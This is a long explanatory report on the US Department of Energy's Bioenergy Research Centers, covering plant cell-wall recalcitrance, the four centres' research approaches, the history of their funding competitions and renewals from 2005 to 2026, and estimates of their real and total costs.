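# The DOE Bioenergy Research Centers and What Two Decades of Mission Funding Achieved

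## What the Bioenergy Research Centers are and the problem they work on

The Bioenergy Research Centers (BRCs) are four large US research partnerships that study how to turn non-food plants into fuels and chemicals. The Department of Energy (DOE) has funded such centres since 2007 through its Biological and Environmental Research programme (BER). A university or a national laboratory leads each centre, and scientists at partner universities, laboratories and companies share the work. The centres do basic research and early technology development but do not run refineries or sell fuel. The department expects companies to adopt some of what the centres develop.

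The centers work with lignocellulosic biomass, the inedible bulk of plants, such as grass stems, leaves, and wood. The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) calls it the most abundant biological material on Earth. American fuel ethanol comes overwhelmingly from maize kernels, which are also food and animal feed. A process that could use stems and wood would have a much larger supply of raw material, and could draw on land that grows food poorly. Cost has held that process back, and much of the cost is due to the plant cell wall.

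### Why plant cell walls are hard to break down

A plant cell wall contains three main polymers, long molecules built from repeating units. Cellulose is a chain of glucose, and so is starch, the part of the maize kernel that distillers ferment. The two differ in how the glucose units join. Starch chains coil loosely and enzymes cut them quickly. In cellulose every second unit sits upside down, so the chain runs straight and packs against its neighbours in stiff cables, or microfibrils. Microbes readily ferment free glucose but can hardly reach it inside a microfibril.

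Hemicellulose is a branched mix of six-carbon sugars, such as glucose, and five-carbon sugars. It surrounds the microfibrils and links to the lignin. Its five-carbon sugars pose a problem because ordinary brewer's yeast cannot ferment xylose, the most common of them. Lignin is a rigid polymer of ring-shaped (aromatic) units, not sugars, that coats the cellulose and hemicellulose and keeps enzymes from reaching them.

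Recalcitrance is the resistance of plant cell walls to breakdown into sugars. The walls have to hold the plant up and keep microbes out, and the same properties make them hard to process in a refinery. *Bioenergy Research Centers*, the U.S. Department of Energy's retrospective on the centers' first ten years, gives the example of a fallen tree, which takes a long time to rot in the forest even though nature has enzymes that can break it down.

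Lignin blocks the enzymes, and when a refinery breaks it up, some of the fragments poison the microbes that should ferment the sugar. Removing it from the plant is also difficult, because plants with too little lignin tend to grow badly or fall over. The department lists among the centres' results that researchers can change lignin's composition and placement, making the wall easier to open, without harming the plant's viability. Viability alone is not enough for a crop, which also has to yield well in a field year after year.

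### From field to product

DOE divides the research into four areas, which together cover the route from the field to the finished product.

The candidate bioenergy crops are mostly tall grasses and fast-growing trees: switchgrass, which is native to the North American prairie; miscanthus, a large Asian grass; sorghum; poplar; and energy cane, a high-fibre relative of sugarcane. Breeders have spent very little time on these compared with the generations they have spent on maize and wheat. Researchers look for genes that raise yield, reduce the need for water and fertiliser, or loosen the cell wall. They then have to test the plants in several regions, because a line that thrives in Florida may fail in Illinois. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bioenergy Research Centers* (2016), the call for proposals that led to the present four centres, ruled out projects on algae, food crops and starch.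 Applicants also had to keep model plants (laboratory species with well-known genetics) to a minimum and work on the crops themselves.

Breaking the crop down, or deconstruction, usually takes two stages. A pretreatment with heat, acid, alkali or a solvent loosens the cell wall. Enzymes then cut the exposed cellulose and hemicellulose into single sugars, leaving the lignin behind. Enzymes are expensive to make in bulk. Pretreatment uses energy and leaves compounds that later inhibit the microbes, so a refinery must either pay to remove them or find a microbe that tolerates them. The Joint BioEnergy Institute in California, one of the four centres, works on pretreatment with ionic liquids, which are salts that are liquid at fairly low temperatures. It aims to develop a method that works on any kind of biomass, so that refineries don't have to depend on a single crop.

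In conversion, yeasts or bacteria, usually with added genes, turn the sugars into a fuel or a chemical. Biologists judge a strain on three measures: titre, the concentration the product reaches in the tank; rate, the speed at which it forms; and yield, the share of the sugar that becomes product. A strain can do well on one and badly on the others, and many fuels become toxic to the microbe as they build up. Lignin needs a separate conversion process because it holds a large part of the plant's carbon, which a refinery wastes or burns for heat if it cannot sell anything made from lignin. Some researchers try to combine breakdown and conversion through consolidated bioprocessing, in which a single microbe, or a mixture of microbes, makes the enzymes and ferments the sugars in one tank. This would remove the cost of buying enzymes separately.

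The remaining area, which DOE calls sustainability, covers cost and environmental effects and runs alongside the others from the start. Techno-economic analysis models a whole production process to estimate the product's cost and show which step affects it most. Life-cycle assessment does the same for environmental burdens such as greenhouse gas emissions. Ecologists supply field data by measuring carbon, nitrogen and water. Researchers run these models early to learn where to focus their work. At CABBI, the University of Illinois centre, a team wrote software called BioSTEAM that performs both analyses quickly and accounts for uncertainty. The team has used it to set targets for both the crop's composition and the refinery. An initial CABBI study of four chemicals from its engineered yeasts found that one, triacetic acid lactone, was close to financially viable.

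CABBI has also run the whole chain once or twice. Its researchers engineered cane plants to store oil in their stems and leaves and grew them in trials in Florida, Mississippi and Illinois. They harvested about 400 kilograms, froze it and shipped it to a processing laboratory, where colleagues extracted the sugar and oil and used them for fermentation. They then treated the fibrous residue with hot water and broke it down to release more sugar, fed that sugar to a yeast that makes oil, and recovered the oil still left in the fibre. The team extrapolated from the field results to an oil yield per hectare almost as high as that of soybeans. The extrapolation is preliminary, and 400 kilograms is a small amount for a commercial refinery, but the work shows how much the groups depend on one another.

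That dependence is the main argument for funding the steps together. A crop with looser cell walls needs a milder pretreatment, which leaves fewer compounds that are toxic to the microbes. A team that works on one step alone can easily improve it in ways that make the next step harder.

### The four centres

The DOE Bioenergy Research Centers' *Delivering Advanced Biofuels & Bioproducts to the Marketplace* (2026) describes how each centre works on crops that suit its part of the country and takes its own approach to turning them into fuels and bioproducts.

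| Centre | Lead institution | Start | Main crops | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center (GLBRC) | University of Wisconsin–Madison, with Michigan State University as close partner | 2007 | Switchgrass, poplar, sorghum | Long-term field studies of energy crops on marginal land; new microbes for conversion |
| Joint BioEnergy Institute (JBEI) | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 2007 | Sorghum, poplar, switchgrass | Ionic liquids that open many kinds of biomass; fast tools for engineering microbes |
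| Center for Bioenergy Innovation (CBI) | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 2017, as successor to a centre of 2007 | Poplar, switchgrass | Better crops from natural genetic variation; breakdown and fermentation in one step; jet fuel |
| Center for Advanced Bioenergy and Bioproducts Innovation (CABBI) | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 2017 | Sorghum, miscanthus, energy cane | Grasses that make oil in their stems; an automated laboratory for engineering yeasts |

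The first three centres, GLBRC, JBEI and the BioEnergy Science Center (BESC) at Oak Ridge, began in 2007. In 2017, CBI replaced BESC and DOE approved the Illinois centre as the fourth, according to CABBI's *More about the Bioenergy Research Centers*. Some encyclopedia pages wrongly date all four centres to 2007.

Each centre is more a network of institutions than a single site. CABBI's 2022 partner list has 21 institutions, including Berkeley and Wisconsin, which lead two of the other centres. The centres also rely on equipment too expensive for any single grant. *The DOE Bioenergy Research Centers* (Slater, Simmons and colleagues, 2015), a joint account by the three original centres, reports that they work closely with the Joint Genome Institute, DOE's DNA-sequencing facility. For the next funding round, DOE offered the centres up to 30% of the institute's annual capacity.

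### One-year money and five-year awards

BER is one of seven research programmes in DOE's Office of Science, which ExecutiveGov's *DOE Opens $400M Office of Science Funding Call for FY 2027* calls the country's biggest funder of basic physical science. BER has a biological side and an earth and environmental side. *Biological and Environmental Research*, DOE's budget request for fiscal year 2027, places the centres on the biological side, in an activity called Genomic Science that also funds smaller projects on plants and microbes.

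Congress votes this money one fiscal year at a time, from October to September, so DOE's 2016 call divides each five-year award into five one-year budget periods. Money for the second and later years, which officials call out-years, depends on what Congress appropriates, on the centre's progress towards its stated objectives, and on its reports and compliance with the terms. When DOE renewed the centres in 2023, only $110 million of the $590 million was for the first year, and the rest depended on the availability of funds, according to Bioenergy News (*US government provides $590 million to renew Bioenergy Research Centers*). A centre director who takes on a doctoral student in the first year is therefore relying on money that Congress will not vote on until the third or fourth.

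### How a centre differs from a short award

The Office of Science also makes short awards, which are grants to one team or a few, usually for about three years and with no expectation of renewal. A centre is larger, runs longer, involves more disciplines and carries an expectation of renewal. Other DOE awards have some of these features without the others, but people tend to treat the four as one thing, "big long-term funding", because the centres have them all.

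The most visible difference is size. In 2016 DOE set funding for a centre at $12.5 million to $30 million a year, and thought $15 million to $25 million would normally be enough. A DOE call using fiscal 2025 money offered $300,000 to $1 million for three-year projects. A centre with $25 million a year spends $1 million in about two weeks. Some awards fall in between, such as those under *Systems Biology Research to Advance Bioenergy Crop Production* (2024), a BER call for research on crop productivity and the microbes that support it. Grantexec, a grants listing site, gives a range of $5 million to $15 million for each award. So a large project can still cover only one part of the chain.

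DOE's Early Career awards customarily run for five years, as long as the award to a centre with hundreds of people, although they are smaller and go to individual scientists. Grantable, in *Early Career Research Program (ECRP)*, lists them at $875,000 to $2.75 million.

DOE's award terms required each centre to do significant work in at least two of the four research areas and support it with computational biology. Each centre also had to explain in its management plan how findings in one area would change the work in another, and how it would add partners and close unproductive projects. That flexibility is of little use in a three-year grant for a single project. Smaller awards can also fund broad research, however. DOE's Energy Frontier Research Centers bring together teams from universities, national laboratories and other institutions on awards of roughly four years, worth $3 million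 to $4.5 million a year each in the 2026 round, according to the listing site HigherGov.

Expectation of renewal is the least formal of the four, and the 2016 call contains no promise of it. In practice the centres have lasted. JBEI began its fourth five-year phase in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab (2023), after outside reviewers had judged each centre on its previous five years. In 2016, though, the existing centres had to compete openly with newcomers, and DOE treated any award to them as a new one. Centres of much the same size, length and breadth therefore faced renewal one time and recompetition another. Holders of short awards have less reason to expect renewal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Funding Opportunities* page directs most BER proposals since fiscal 2026 to an annual open call, where a team that has finished a project competes for its next one against all other applicants.

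If a centre achieves something that a short award could not, the cause might be its budget, its five-year term, its mix of disciplines or its researchers' confidence that funding would continue. The centres have all four, so comparing them offers little help in separating the effects.

### From 2005 to 2026

In December 2005 DOE held a workshop on the barriers to cellulosic ethanol (ethanol made from lignocellulosic biomass), and the 2006 workshop report made the scientific case for the centres. GLBRC, JBEI and BESC started in 2007 and entered a second five-year phase around 2012. Workshops in 2013 and 2014 reviewed the remaining barriers to producing other fuels and chemicals, and in March 2016 DOE opened the programme to competition with those products as the target. In 2017 DOE chose four centres, keeping GLBRC and JBEI, replacing BESC with CBI, and adding CABBI. In March 2023 it announced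 that it would renew all four for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, DOE planned to recompete the whole programme and asked Congress to cut BER's funding from $854 million to $396 million. By June 2026, the American Geophysical Union was reporting that a House bill would provide $800 million (AGU 2026).

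## Setting the first mission and choosing the centres, 2005 to 2007

In his State of the Union address of January 2006, President George W. Bush promised more money for research on ethanol from wood chips, stalks and switchgrass, as part of a plan to replace imported oil. His energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, then set targets of a competitive $1.07 a gallon by 2012 and enough ethanol by 2030 to displace 30% of the country's gasoline, according to the Department of Energy's *A Scientific Roadmap for Making Cellulosic Ethanol a Practical Alternative to Gasoline* (2006). At the time, American distillers made 4.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year from maize.

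The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) projected that cellulosic ethanol with the same energy as a gallon of gasoline would cost about $3.00 to make commercially. The 2012 price goal was about $1.42 for the same amount, and ethanol from maize already cost about $1.35.

The research plan came from scientists who had met seven weeks before the speech. On 7–9 December 2005, DOE's BER and its applied Office of the Biomass Program brought more than 50 of them to Rockville, Maryland, to define the obstacles to a rapid expansion of cellulosic ethanol and how modern biology could speed up that expansion.

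### Working back from the 2030 target

The workshop's report, the Department of Energy's *Breaking the Biological Barriers to Cellulosic Ethanol*, appeared in June 2006 and includes a calculation of what the fuel goal would require. Americans burned 139 billion gallons of gasoline in 2004, so the 30% goal came to about 42 billion. Because ethanol carries less energy per gallon, DOE estimated that replacing that much gasoline would take 60 billion gallons of ethanol. (DOE's July summary loosely gave the 60 billion as gallons of gasoline.) At 80 gallons of ethanol from a dry ton of biomass and 10 tons from an acre, the country would need 750 million tons of biomass, 75 million acres and 600 refineries making 100 million gallons a year each. In 2004 it had 81 ethanol plants, which averaged about 42 million gallons a year.

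Both yields were hopes for the future. Switchgrass hybrids had reached 10 tons an acre in research plots, but existing sources of biomass gave about 5 tons an acre and 65 gallons a ton, so 60 billion gallons would take about 185 million acres. Better crops and better conversion could cut the land needed by more than half, which is the strongest link between the fuel target and the biology that BER funded. DOE also relied on a 2005 study, done with the Department of Agriculture, which estimated that American farms and forests could supply 1.37 billion dry tons of biomass a year and still meet demand for food and timber. That estimate assumed a 50% rise in maize and wheat yields and was for the middle of the century, not 2030.

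The Department of Energy planned the work in three five-year phases. In the first, the research phase, researchers would learn to use existing materials such as maize stalks, make enzymes cheaper, and find microbes that ferment all the sugars. By the end of the second, the deployment phase, farmers would have crops bred for energy and refineries would have better enzymes and strains. By the end of the third, each region would have its own crop and refinery process, designed together. Counting from 2006, the deployment phase would run from 2011 to 2016, so the 2012 price goal fell near its start.

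### The obstacles

DOE called recalcitrance the "core barrier" and grouped the other obstacles by stage (crops, breakdown of the cell wall, and fermentation) without ranking them. *U.S. Department of Energy's Genomics:GTL Bioenergy Research Centers* (Orbach, 2006), a set of papers that DOE's under secretary for science issued for prospective bidders, lists in more detail what biologists did not know.

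Several thousand genes probably help build a plant cell wall, and researchers had identified very few of them. Breeding trees by ordinary crossing takes decades, and genetic markers could remove many of the slow steps. Soil scientists did not know how the amount of stalks left on a field affects the soil.

The slowest step in making ethanol from cellulose was getting sugar out of its crystalline regions, which even water cannot enter. Yeast engineered to consume xylose still used up all the glucose first, then consumed the xylose much more slowly. The enzymes that break down cellulose work best above 40°C, too hot for the ethanol-making microbes of the day, so a refinery could not run both steps in one tank at full speed. Mixed cultures might get around this, but nobody understood how to keep one stable.

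These are good research questions, but no one could say in 2006 which answer would lower the price of a gallon of fuel, or by how much.

### A change of plan in early 2006

Since 2000 BER had run Genomics:GTL, a successor to the Human Genome Project that studied whole networks of genes and proteins in microbes and plants. The programme's 2005 roadmap proposed four large facilities rather than research centres, each with one function: making proteins, imaging molecular complexes, measuring all the proteins in a cell, and modelling cells. Scientists everywhere would use the data. DOE opened bidding for the first, the *Genomics:GTL Facility for the Production and Characterization of Proteins and Molecular Tags*, on 9 January 2006. It cancelled the call on 28 March, two weeks before full applications were due.

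In between, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed the programme. Orbach recounts that the committee praised the science but wanted four institutes, each working on a single problem, such as bioenergy or carbon storage, with most of the equipment it needed in one place. The case for the older plan rested on the Human Genome Project, which had finished early and under budget by producing data in large quantities and leaving the hypotheses for later. DOE accepted the committee's view that collecting data this way alone was unlikely to yield results for its energy mission within a reasonable time. It opened the new competition on 1 August.

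### The first call for proposals

The Department of Energy's *GTL Bioenergy Research Centers* (2006), call number DE-PS02-06ER64304, offered up to two awards of up to $125 million each over five years. A centre could receive $25 million in its first year to set up, then up to $25 million a year to operate. DOE would not pay for new buildings, so bidders had to lease or renovate. It expected the centres to start operating between October 2008 and January 2009.

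Liquid transport fuel was the top priority and cellulosic ethanol the most likely early candidate, but applicants could also propose work on hydrogen, biodiesel or methane. They had to do basic research and carry it far enough for applied researchers to take over. DOE asked for deliverables and benchmarks tied to short-, intermediate- and long-term goals, but it also asked how the centre would change direction when something promising turned up. Applicants had to reconcile these competing demands within a 75-page plan.

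DOE's own laboratories could bid, as could any American university, company or nonprofit, except some nonprofits that lobbied. Foreign institutions could sell supplies or give advice, but they could not take part in the research, even unpaid. This was a drawback because European groups had studied miscanthus extensively, while Americans were just starting to test it.

Outside reviewers judged the bids on five criteria, in descending order of weight:

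1. scientific and technical merit, including the ability to shift direction
2. the approach, including outside oversight, training and data management
3. the people and resources
4. the budget
5. environment, safety, health and security

None of the five covered the price of ethanol or the 2030 volume. Applicants had to explain how they would contribute to DOE's bioenergy goals, but reviewers mostly measured each plan against the applicant's own goals. A group of federal officials then went over the reviews, and a selection official made the choice. That official could also weigh how varied the research was, how well a centre fitted the rest of the programme, whether it could attract leading scientists, and whether it had a strategy for raising other money. DOE did not require bidders to share the cost, but those who offered to could expect some credit.

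### Three winners, and what DOE promised them

The Department of Energy (DOE) chose the BioEnergy Science Center (BESC) at Oak Ridge, the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center (GLBRC) at Wisconsin and the Joint BioEnergy Institute (JBEI) at Berkeley. DOE's *Transformational Science Fueling America's Future* lists 18 universities, seven DOE laboratories, at least one nonprofit and a range of companies among the partners. The call for proposals still offered only two awards when it was amended two days before the deadline of 1 February 2007, so the bidders had planned for a harder competition. The money for the third centre came through the department's budget request for fiscal 2008.

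The total awarded to the three centres is uncertain because DOE's account of the winners lists directors and partners but no dollar figures. Three awards would come to $375 million at the ceiling set in the call, or $315 million at the bottom of the range DOE expected. The department's *DOE Bioenergy Research Centers* describes a plan to fund the first five years of operation, subject to contract terms and congressional appropriations. Each centre also brought in state and corporate money.

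The U.S. Department of Energy later summarised how the three divided up, or failed to divide up, the work:

| Centre | Crops | Breaking biomass down | Making the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLBRC | New forms of lignin; more starch and oil in the plant | Match enzymes and pretreatment to each kind of biomass; grow the enzymes inside maize stems and leaves | Take a microbe that makes ethanol and teach it to digest biomass |
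| JBEI | Change the links in lignin, in model plants first and then in switchgrass | Ionic liquids; enzymes from the rainforest floor | Build microbes that make fuels other than ethanol |
| BESC | Poplar and switchgrass that need little or no harsh pretreatment | Enzymes and microbes from hot springs | Take a microbe that digests biomass and teach it to make ethanol |

### Why three centres, and why they overlapped

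DOE argued that problems this complex needed several centres, with teams working on them in different ways. The best evidence for this is in the last column of the table, which shows that GLBRC and BESC took opposite approaches to the same one-tank process. In 2007 nobody could know which kind of microbe would be easier to engineer. A single centre could have tried both approaches, but a director with one budget and an upcoming review would have had good reason to drop the weaker one early.

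However, having three centres meant three sets of managers, three start-up budgets and three lines of automated equipment. GLBRC had a robot that could grind and weigh 350 plant samples a day, BESC tested more than 1,000 samples a week for how easily enzymes broke them down, and JBEI built its own chips for screening enzymes. The teams were also not fully independent, since Oak Ridge led BESC and was a partner in GLBRC.

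DOE organised the centres by mission, whereas the cancelled facilities would have been organised by technique. It planned two more, for environmental clean-up and carbon storage, and let each bioenergy centre cover the whole chain from crop to fuel, so a centre could adjust its plants to suit its own microbes. The drawback was duplication, and the main protection against it was the selection official's power to favour a varied set of bids. But DOE had not assigned subjects beforehand and could only choose among the plans it received.

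### Laboratory or university, centre or grants

Two national laboratories and one university won the competition to lead the centres. DOE would fund the lead laboratories through field work authorizations, which it uses for its own laboratories, and the lead university through a cooperative agreement, which required the two sides to negotiate how involved the department would be. In both cases, the lead's funding covered the universities and companies on its team, while DOE paid partner laboratories directly. All three centres had partner laboratories funded this way.

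A laboratory starts with large instruments on site and experience of big projects, and the reviewers had to ask about experience managing work at a comparable scale. Universities have students, and a public university in a farm state also has agronomists and field stations. The contrast is less sharp in practice because all three teams included both laboratories and universities. DOE was in the awkward position of running an open contest in which its own laboratories competed, so it used outside peer reviewers under conflict-of-interest agreements.

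DOE could also have funded separate grants instead of centres. At $1 million a project, the maximum funding for one centre would have paid for 125 grants. Each could have produced an unexpected result, and DOE could easily have stopped funding those that failed. Orbach claimed that concentrating people and equipment would be faster, more effective and cheaper. The screening lines at the three centres give his claim some support, since a three-year grant could hardly have paid for one. However, DOE did not publish a cost comparison with the claim. It never had to choose outright between centres and grants. It kept funding individual investigators, and in the same period it joined the Department of Agriculture in a separate competition, *Plant Feedstock Genomics for Bioenergy*, for basic research on energy plants.

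### Sequencing at the Joint Genome Institute

The Department of Energy told bidders to arrange DNA sequencing with the department's facilities and leave the cost out of their budgets, so none of the centres had to build a sequencing operation. The Joint Genome Institute would sequence the genomes of switchgrass, poplar and the microbes that digest them, and the centres would work out what the genes did. Sequencing machines are expensive and quickly go out of date, so it made sense to share one well-equipped site, which other BER researchers could also use.

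Under this arrangement, a centre that needed a genome had to rely on capacity its director did not control. The arrangement also means that a centre's award understates its cost to the public, which matters when comparing the centres with ordinary grants. Knowledge of what genes and enzymes do was scarcer than sequencing. Orbach called sequencing only a first step, and most of the gaps on his list concern the functions of genes and enzymes.

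### Doubts about biology as the bottleneck

DOE held that incremental improvement would not be enough and that making cellulosic ethanol cheap would take breakthroughs in basic science. Engineers who worked on the process agreed with DOE that pretreatment and enzymes were the steps where costs could fall most. But some warned against spending limited research money on things that would get cheaper anyway as companies built plants and learned to run them. In their view, the industry lacked first plants and investors willing to risk money on one.

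DOE's papers partly support this objection. In the 2006 call, the department cited two studies from 2004 for the claim that cellulosic ethanol could compete with gasoline, then wrote a few lines later that this would take revolutionary breakthroughs. The two statements are consistent only if the studies were describing a mature industry, and whether research or construction would create that industry sooner was debatable. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured the fuel, wanted $1.1 billion for research, development and demonstration between 2006 and 2012, 45% of it for overcoming recalcitrance.

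The centres opened fully in early fiscal 2009, about three years before the 2012 price goal. That is less time than it takes to breed and test a new tree, so any price reduction by then would have to come mostly from work already under way in the applied programme. The centres' research could help meet the 2030 target, but that target also required 600 refineries, or 25 new ones every year from 2006. If builders waited for the deployment phase to end in 2016, they would have to open about 43 a year. Federal law at the time required only 250 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol a year from 2013, less than half of one per cent of the 60 billion gallons targeted for 2030.

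## Renewing the centres and keeping the money steady

The first awards to GLBRC, JBEI and BESC covered five years. DOE renewed the existing centres without competition in 2013 and 2023. It held an open competition in 2016 and 2017, and planned another in its budget request for fiscal 2027. So far the programme has followed a ten-year cycle, with a competition at the start and a review of the incumbents halfway through.

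### The second term

On 4 April 2013 DOE announced that it would fund the three centres for another five years, a decision based only on their own record. Independent teams had reviewed each centre every year, and DOE's *DOE Announces Five-Year Renewal of Funding for Bioenergy Research Centers* (2013) reported consistently high marks for scientific productivity and for how well the centres managed and integrated their research. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2013) also linked the renewal to positive outside reviews.

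DOE's announcement did not give the marks or the threshold below which a centre would have lost its funding. Every centre has passed its renewals, three in 2013 and four in 2023. That could be because the centres were strong or because reviewers seldom refuse. A yearly review can be useful even if it never closes a centre, because a director who learns in the second year that a project is weak has time to drop it.

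As evidence, DOE mostly pointed the public to the centres' output of more than 1,100 peer-reviewed papers and over 400 invention disclosures or patent applications. Officials did not mention the price of ethanol, although the 2012 deadline for reaching $1.07 a gallon had just passed. For the new term, they wanted the centres to bring their methods to maturity, open new lines of research and get results to market faster.

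Each centre would receive $25 million a year. Berkeley Lab puts JBEI's first award at $125 million, the most the 2006 call allowed for one centre, and DOE described all three centres as funded at $25 million a year. The three centres therefore probably received the full $375 million over the first five years. The total for the second term was the same, with no increase for inflation. Payment depended on Congress and, according to the University of Georgia, a BESC partner, on continued positive reviews.

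### The open competition of 2016 and 2017

Three years later the centres had to compete to stay in the programme. DOE issued its call on 30 March 2016 and accepted pre-applications until 17 June and full applications until 30 September.

DOE's own laboratories, American universities, companies, consortia and most nonprofits could lead a bid. State and tribal governments and other federal agencies could join a team but not lead one. DOE also let foreign institutions join, which the 2006 rules had forbidden. By 2023 the University of Adelaide was a JBEI partner, and GLBRC had collaborators at the University of British Columbia.

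DOE expected to have $89 million a year for the centres, compared with $75 million for the existing three. Bidders could ask for $12.5 million to $30 million a year, but had to justify carefully any request outside $15 million to $25 million. The money would pay for three centres and part of a fourth at $25 million each, or almost six at $15 million. DOE left the number of awards open and reserved the right to make none.

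Applicants had to work in at least two of the four research areas, a low minimum for a programme whose original centres had each covered every step from crop to fuel. A university strong in plants and microbes could now bid without a pretreatment laboratory, as long as it connected its plant and microbe research.

DOE kept the five review criteria of 2006 in the same order and added a sixth, the centre's structure and management plan, which it ranked just above the budget. Reviewers were to ask whether the centre would have a scientific advisory board, how it would protect and promote its inventions, and whether early- and mid-career scientists would get management experience. As in 2006, DOE did not make the likely cost of the fuel a criterion.

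It also had no criterion for what an existing centre had achieved in the previous ten years. The incumbents still had advantages. Reviewers would consider whether a bidder's leaders had managed projects of comparable size, and whether the bidder had access to suitable space and instruments. Few biology groups outside the three centres had probably run a project costing $25 million a year. DOE could also consider a bidder's history on earlier federal awards when it judged the risk of a new one.

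Newcomers had some help too. They could spend part of the first year's money on leases, renovation and equipment, but not on new buildings. DOE had excluded ethanol from the fuels it would support, which made some of the incumbents' experience less relevant. The official who made the final choice could favour bids that widened the range of research, and new teams could more easily show that theirs did.

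### Oak Ridge starts again and Illinois joins

The Department of Energy (2017) announced the winners on 17 July 2017, more than 15 months after the call. Wisconsin, Berkeley and Oak Ridge won again, and the University of Illinois joined them. The Department did not give the number of bids, so it is hard to tell how close the contest was.

The Wisconsin and Berkeley centres kept their names, while Oak Ridge won funding for a new centre, CBI, which replaced BESC. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *DOE funds Center for Bioenergy Innovation at ORNL* (2017) linked the new centres to the development of specialty plants and processes for a new generation of biofuels and bioproducts. CBI kept BESC's main crops and its one-step approach to breakdown and fermentation, but switched from ethanol to jet fuel and chemicals.

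Even the people involved date the change differently. In 2023 Berkeley Lab listed CBI among the centres DOE established in 2007, although Oak Ridge's centre was then BESC. One of the three original centres closed after ten years if they are counted by name, but no incumbent lead institution has lost a competition. Counting by lead institution better shows whether the money stayed in place, since Oak Ridge has had an award in every round. It is a poor guide to whether partners kept their funding, because a lead institution can keep its award and still drop a university from the team.

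CABBI, the Illinois centre, would make chemicals and drop-in fuels (fuels that existing engines can burn without modification) directly in plant tissues. The idea was not new to the programme, as GLBRC had been trying to raise the oil content of plants since 2007, but CABBI made it its main theme. The larger budget also made room for a fourth centre. If DOE had kept the total at $75 million, four equal centres would have had less than $19 million each.

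DOE announced $40 million for fiscal 2018, less than half of the $89 million in the call. That is $10 million a centre, which is below the minimum that DOE had allowed bidders to request. The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center (GLBRC) later reported in *GLBRC receives five year funding renewal* (2023) that its lifetime awards exceeded $410 million, including $27.5 million for 2023. Subtracting that year and $250 million for the first two terms leaves about $132 million for the third, or $26.5 million a year. This suggests that the rest of the money arrived and that the $40 million was probably a first instalment. Older awards may also have had money left, since Berkeley Lab had expected JBEI's second-term funding to last through 2018.

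### The renewal of 2023

In 2023 DOE again considered only the existing centres, and on 17 March, after the outside review, it renewed all four. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $590 Million To Increase Bioenergy Research* (2023) lists $110 million for the first year and up to $120 million for each of the next four, if funds were available. Each centre received $27.5 million in the first year. If DOE splits the later money equally, each can receive up to $30 million a year for the remaining four years, for a maximum of $147.5 million over the term. GLBRC gave the same total as the maximum for its own award.

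In the 2016 competition reviewers compared plans, so a centre could win by proposing something new. DOE says it based the 2023 renewal on performance, which favoured centres that had delivered what they promised. A director who takes over after a competition has good reason to carry out the plan for five years and then rethink it as the next call approaches. This combination may suit research that needs both patience and new ideas, but DOE sets the date of the call, which may not match the point at which a line of research stops being productive.

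DOE also set aside part of the new money for the four centres to work together on shared goals, according to Berkeley Lab. This was quite different from the 2007 case for having several centres, which was that separate teams would try different approaches. The 2016 call had already required each centre to plan for coordination with the others. Joint work reduces duplication but makes it more likely that all four centres will make the same mistake. The sum set aside is unknown, so it is hard to say how far DOE moved from the 2007 approach.

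Officials wrote that the renewal "represents the culmination" of the centres' research. They may have meant this only as praise, but they did not say what would follow in 2027.

### What level funding was worth

The centres' budgets look steady over 15 years, and even rose slightly. Inflation changes the picture.

JBEI's first award was $125 million over five years, or $25 million a year, which serves here as the 2008 budget for each centre. In 2023 each centre received $27.5 million, 10% more. The US consumer price index averaged about 215.3 in 2008 and 304.7 in 2023, a rise of about 41.5%, so a centre would have needed about $35.4 million in 2023 to match its 2008 budget. In real terms, each centre's annual budget had fallen by 22%, or about $7.9 million in 2023 dollars.

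Part of the loss in buying power came before the recent rise in prices. A centre still receiving $25 million in 2018 had lost about 14% since 2008. The higher ceiling of $30 million for fiscal 2024 would have helped a little, but after inflation it was still worth only about 82% of the 2008 budget.

Consumer prices are only a rough guide to what research costs. The centres spend much of their money on salaries, which can rise faster or slower than consumer prices. The early budgets also had to cover leases and equipment, so not all of the $25 million in 2008 went on research. Some things that biologists buy have become far cheaper, DNA sequencing most of all. But the centres were already getting most of their sequencing free from the Joint Genome Institute, so they saved less from the fall in price than other laboratories did.

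DOE kept the programme's total budget roughly level in real terms but divided it among four centres instead of three. Three centres at $25 million each cost $75 million in 2008, or about $106 million in 2023 prices, and DOE spent $110 million on four centres in 2023. Wisconsin, Berkeley and Oak Ridge each lost about a fifth of their buying power, and Illinois gained a centre. The change was worthwhile if the fourth centre added more than the other three lost, but there is no way to observe what the programme would have achieved without it.

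### Total spending so far

DOE does not seem to publish a total cost for the centres, so it has to be estimated from the size of the awards. The estimate is $1.6 billion to $1.75 billion by the end of fiscal 2026.

| Fiscal years | Centres | Low estimate ($ million) | High estimate ($ million) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3 | 375 | 375 | $25 million a year for each centre |
| 2013–2017 | 3 | 375 | 375 | The same |
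| 2018–2022 | 4 | 445 | 530 | Low: $89 million a year, as in the 2016 call. High: every centre received what GLBRC's figures imply |
| 2023–2026 | 4 | 440 | 470 | Low: $110 million every year. High: $110 million, then $120 million a year |
| Total | | 1,635 | 1,750 | |

These amounts are in nominal dollars. Converting each term's funding at the price level of its middle year gives a total of about $2 billion in 2023 dollars.

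The third term is the least certain because the only evidence for the high estimate comes from one centre, GLBRC. It might have received more than the others, since DOE let bidders ask for different amounts. The estimate for 2026 could also be too high, as the part of BER's budget that pays for the centres fell by almost a quarter that year. If the centres lost the same share, the low total would drop by about $26 million.

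The range excludes the Joint Genome Institute's work for the centres and the X-ray and neutron facilities that the centres' researchers can use free of charge. States and companies have also contributed, but their money is not a cost to DOE.

### Two requests to cut BER by more than half

For most of the programme's life the yearly vote in Congress made little visible difference to the centres. It began to matter in 2025.

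The Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2026 Congressional Justification* requested $394.9 million for BER, compared with $870 million the year before. It proposed cutting Genomic Science, the activity that funds the centres, by about half, from $340.9 million to $166.5 million, but its budget tables do not list the centres separately. Under the plan, the centres would "downsize teams", restructure their teams and collaborations, and concentrate on the remaining basic problems of making fuels and chemicals from plants. Fiscal 2026 was the fourth year of the centres' five-year awards from DOE.

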